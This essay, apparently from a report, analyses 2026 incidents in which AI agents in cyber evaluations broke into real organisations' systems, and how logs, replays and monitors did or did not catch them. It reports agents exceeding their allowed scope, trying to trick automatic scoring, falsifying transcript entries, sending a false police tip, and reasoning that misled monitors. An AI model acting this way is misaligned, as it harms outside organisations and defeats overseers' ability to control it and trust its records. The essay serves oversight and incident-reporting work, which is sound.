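On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

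Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and had found all three incidents by the second. Its records had contained evidence of the earliest incident for about three months. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic writes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an hourly check might have stopped it partway.

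The July search also missed an incident. In August, staff collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR found a set that the search had left out. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cyber evaluations. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

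Finding all four again is weaker evidence than it may seem from the figure of 481 million. A search with a 0.47 probability of detecting each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of all such incidents. The staff also knew about these four before they started.

### Three days, then one hour

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber evaluation with seven models. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

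But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had none designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. In the most serious case, the agent failed because a person outside the institute refused to approve its submission. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Staff then combined automated scans of the transcripts with expert reading and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

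| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI can't yet tell from the transcripts when an agent realised it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

### Why the two rates can't be compared

Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval would be 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000.

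The six runs weren't independent. Four were runs of the same evaluation with the same model, and all four reached the same organisation. If Anthropic had run that evaluation ten times as often, it might have found about 40 such runs, and the rate would have been about seven times as high without any change in the model. Counting incidents instead of runs gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.2. Even the incidents had a common cause, because they all happened in test environments that one partner company had built and that had internet access by mistake.

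AISI's rate is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%, about 1,900 times Anthropic's. The two rates can't be used to compare how likely the agents were to misbehave in the same situation, because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic had intended its agents to have none. A run without a connection can't affect an outside organisation, so the useful denominator for Anthropic would be the number of runs with an open connection, which its July post doesn't give.

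Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's total depends heavily on its choice of models, since nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5. Its runs also weren't independent, because some agents left material online that later agents found and used. AISI's staff could examine 122 runs much more closely than anyone could examine 141,006.

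In Anthropic's later search, the rate was seven affected runs out of 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 per 100 million. That is almost 3,000 times lower than the July rate, even though the number of known cases had gone up, because the denominator was so much larger. BTW Media warns that a percentage calculated from the July review would be falsely precise. Neither rate applies to products in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that normally come with these models.

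### What replays added to the record

In July, Anthropic found one of the incidents somewhat reassuring because an internal research model had identified its target as real and stopped by itself. The company then reran the model from that point many times, with another model simulating the tool responses. The research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

The transcript was accurate, but it recorded an unusual outcome. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely related, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is more likely.

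Replays also helped correct an early explanation. In July Anthropic wrote, largely on the basis of its models' written reasoning, that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. For Mythos 5, the company later showed each tool result from the transcript by itself to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

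A program that relies on an agent's written reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but they detected the other incidents in the test. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably detected this kind of behaviour.

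The company also used a transcript to test a remedy. It inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, just before the point where Mythos 5 had taken a harmful action. The model stopped in 90% of replays, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to follow such a rule hours after receiving it in its instructions at the start of a long run.

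These experiments resemble Shah's method of changing one step and continuing the run, and they require the model as well as the transcript. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its quotations and look for evidence the company missed. But outsiders can't repeat the replays of the research model because Anthropic has not released it. METR has an agreement to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

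### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In the largest of these incidents, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access between 11 and 13 July to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before that.

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cyber evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added restrictions. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the events that led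 to the Hugging Face incident began the next day.

Better logging alone would probably not have prevented this, because the monitoring had produced alerts and staff had connected at least one of them to the right evaluation. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the agents' messages to each other were significant. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

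Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received another alert about its internal systems, but the alert at first seemed unrelated to the intrusion.

The two companies compared records on 20 July and found that they were looking at the same incident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. The name of an OpenAI server had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. This shows a practical advantage of separate custody, since the link would have been harder to establish from only one company's logs.

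### What outside investigators could and couldn't reconstruct

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. It concludes that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

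The records also changed the explanation for the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to their test. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Nobody could have worked this out from Hugging Face's logs alone, because those recorded the agents' actions but not their reasoning or most of their messages.

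The investigators acknowledged that their transcripts were incomplete. They searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages, and from this estimated that they had captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some transcripts had gaps or seemed to end early, and agents had also communicated elsewhere.

The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps. Without these estimates, they might have struggled to tell which agent had an idea first and which had copied it.

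In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified entries to show a different action from the one they had taken. Hash chains don't protect against this. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had hidden anything much larger, because they would then have expected to see some cases in between. But they could not rule it out, since a successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

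The amount of text was another problem, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

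They also couldn't question or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevents the kind of replay that changed Anthropic's conclusions. An organisation that expects to investigate such incidents would need a secure place where it can still run the model.

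Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that even if a company finds no bulk extraction in the logs it reviewed, data could have left by a route those logs don't cover.

### When one side holds the data

METR could examine only the data OpenAI provided, although OpenAI provided more when asked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. A customer or an injured person usually has much less access and may have to go to court to get any.

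In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a driver-assistance system rather than an agent, the plaintiffs hired an expert who recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. In 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot switched on ran off the end of a road in Florida and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her companion. The car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash, and the expert recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied having hidden the data deliberately. In August 2025, a jury found the company one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

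The plaintiffs were lucky that the car had survived with a copy. But if a bank says it can't find the log of a blocked payment, the customer can't recover it from her phone. She couldn't reconstruct the log from an outside copy of its latest hash either.

### Months before anyone hears

Records can show what happened long before the people affected learn about it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Until then, the government could not check its own logs for an incident it didn't know about, and an organisation may delete such logs after a few months.

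*Profitable Panic*, a critical opinion newsletter, describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a website about unsolved murders during automated testing in July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, at least 59 days later, and told the police on 7 October, after another nine days. Reading logs faster would shorten the first delay, while a legal deadline for notification would affect only the second.

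The security company Manifold Security has collected 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The incidents in its Agent Incident Ledger took place between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12%, or about seven incidents, gave the exact model and version, which an outsider would need to reproduce the incident.

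Manifold counts 11 incidents that a security control caught and 18 that someone found in a later review. It also reports that none of the disclosures included action logs. That seems too absolute, since Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, but such releases are clearly rare. Manifold sells security for AI systems and benefits if companies worry about those systems, so its classifications deserve an independent check.

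### The incidents that nobody publishes

Manifold's ledger contains only incidents that became public, and a company has little reason to announce that a monitor stopped an agent after two minutes. Security controls may therefore stop a larger share of incidents than the 11 out of 59 (19%) in the ledger.

A ledger like Manifold's can't measure how well logs and monitors prevent harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that agents exceed their scope 100 times and monitors stop 80 of these cases early. Companies publish 4 of those 80. The other 20 affect somebody outside the company, so 16 of them become public. A ledger of the 20 published cases would show that monitors stopped 20% of them, although they stopped 80% of all cases.

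Missing records distort this tally, as they do other incident counts. Anthropic's four incidents became public because the company had kept transcripts and later searched them.

One remedy is to collect near misses as well as incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases. On 16 October 2026, three US government agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents, in which a highly capable agent takes a significant action that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without being told to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, argues that organisations should report near misses of this kind in a common format that includes the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, the containment steps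 and the effects.

The bank could log a near miss for its payment agent each time the code between the model and the payment system changes "dismiss" to "escalate". If the bank published the yearly total alongside the number of alerts on which the sanctions tool reported a match, outsiders could see how often the code had stopped the agent from breaking the rule.
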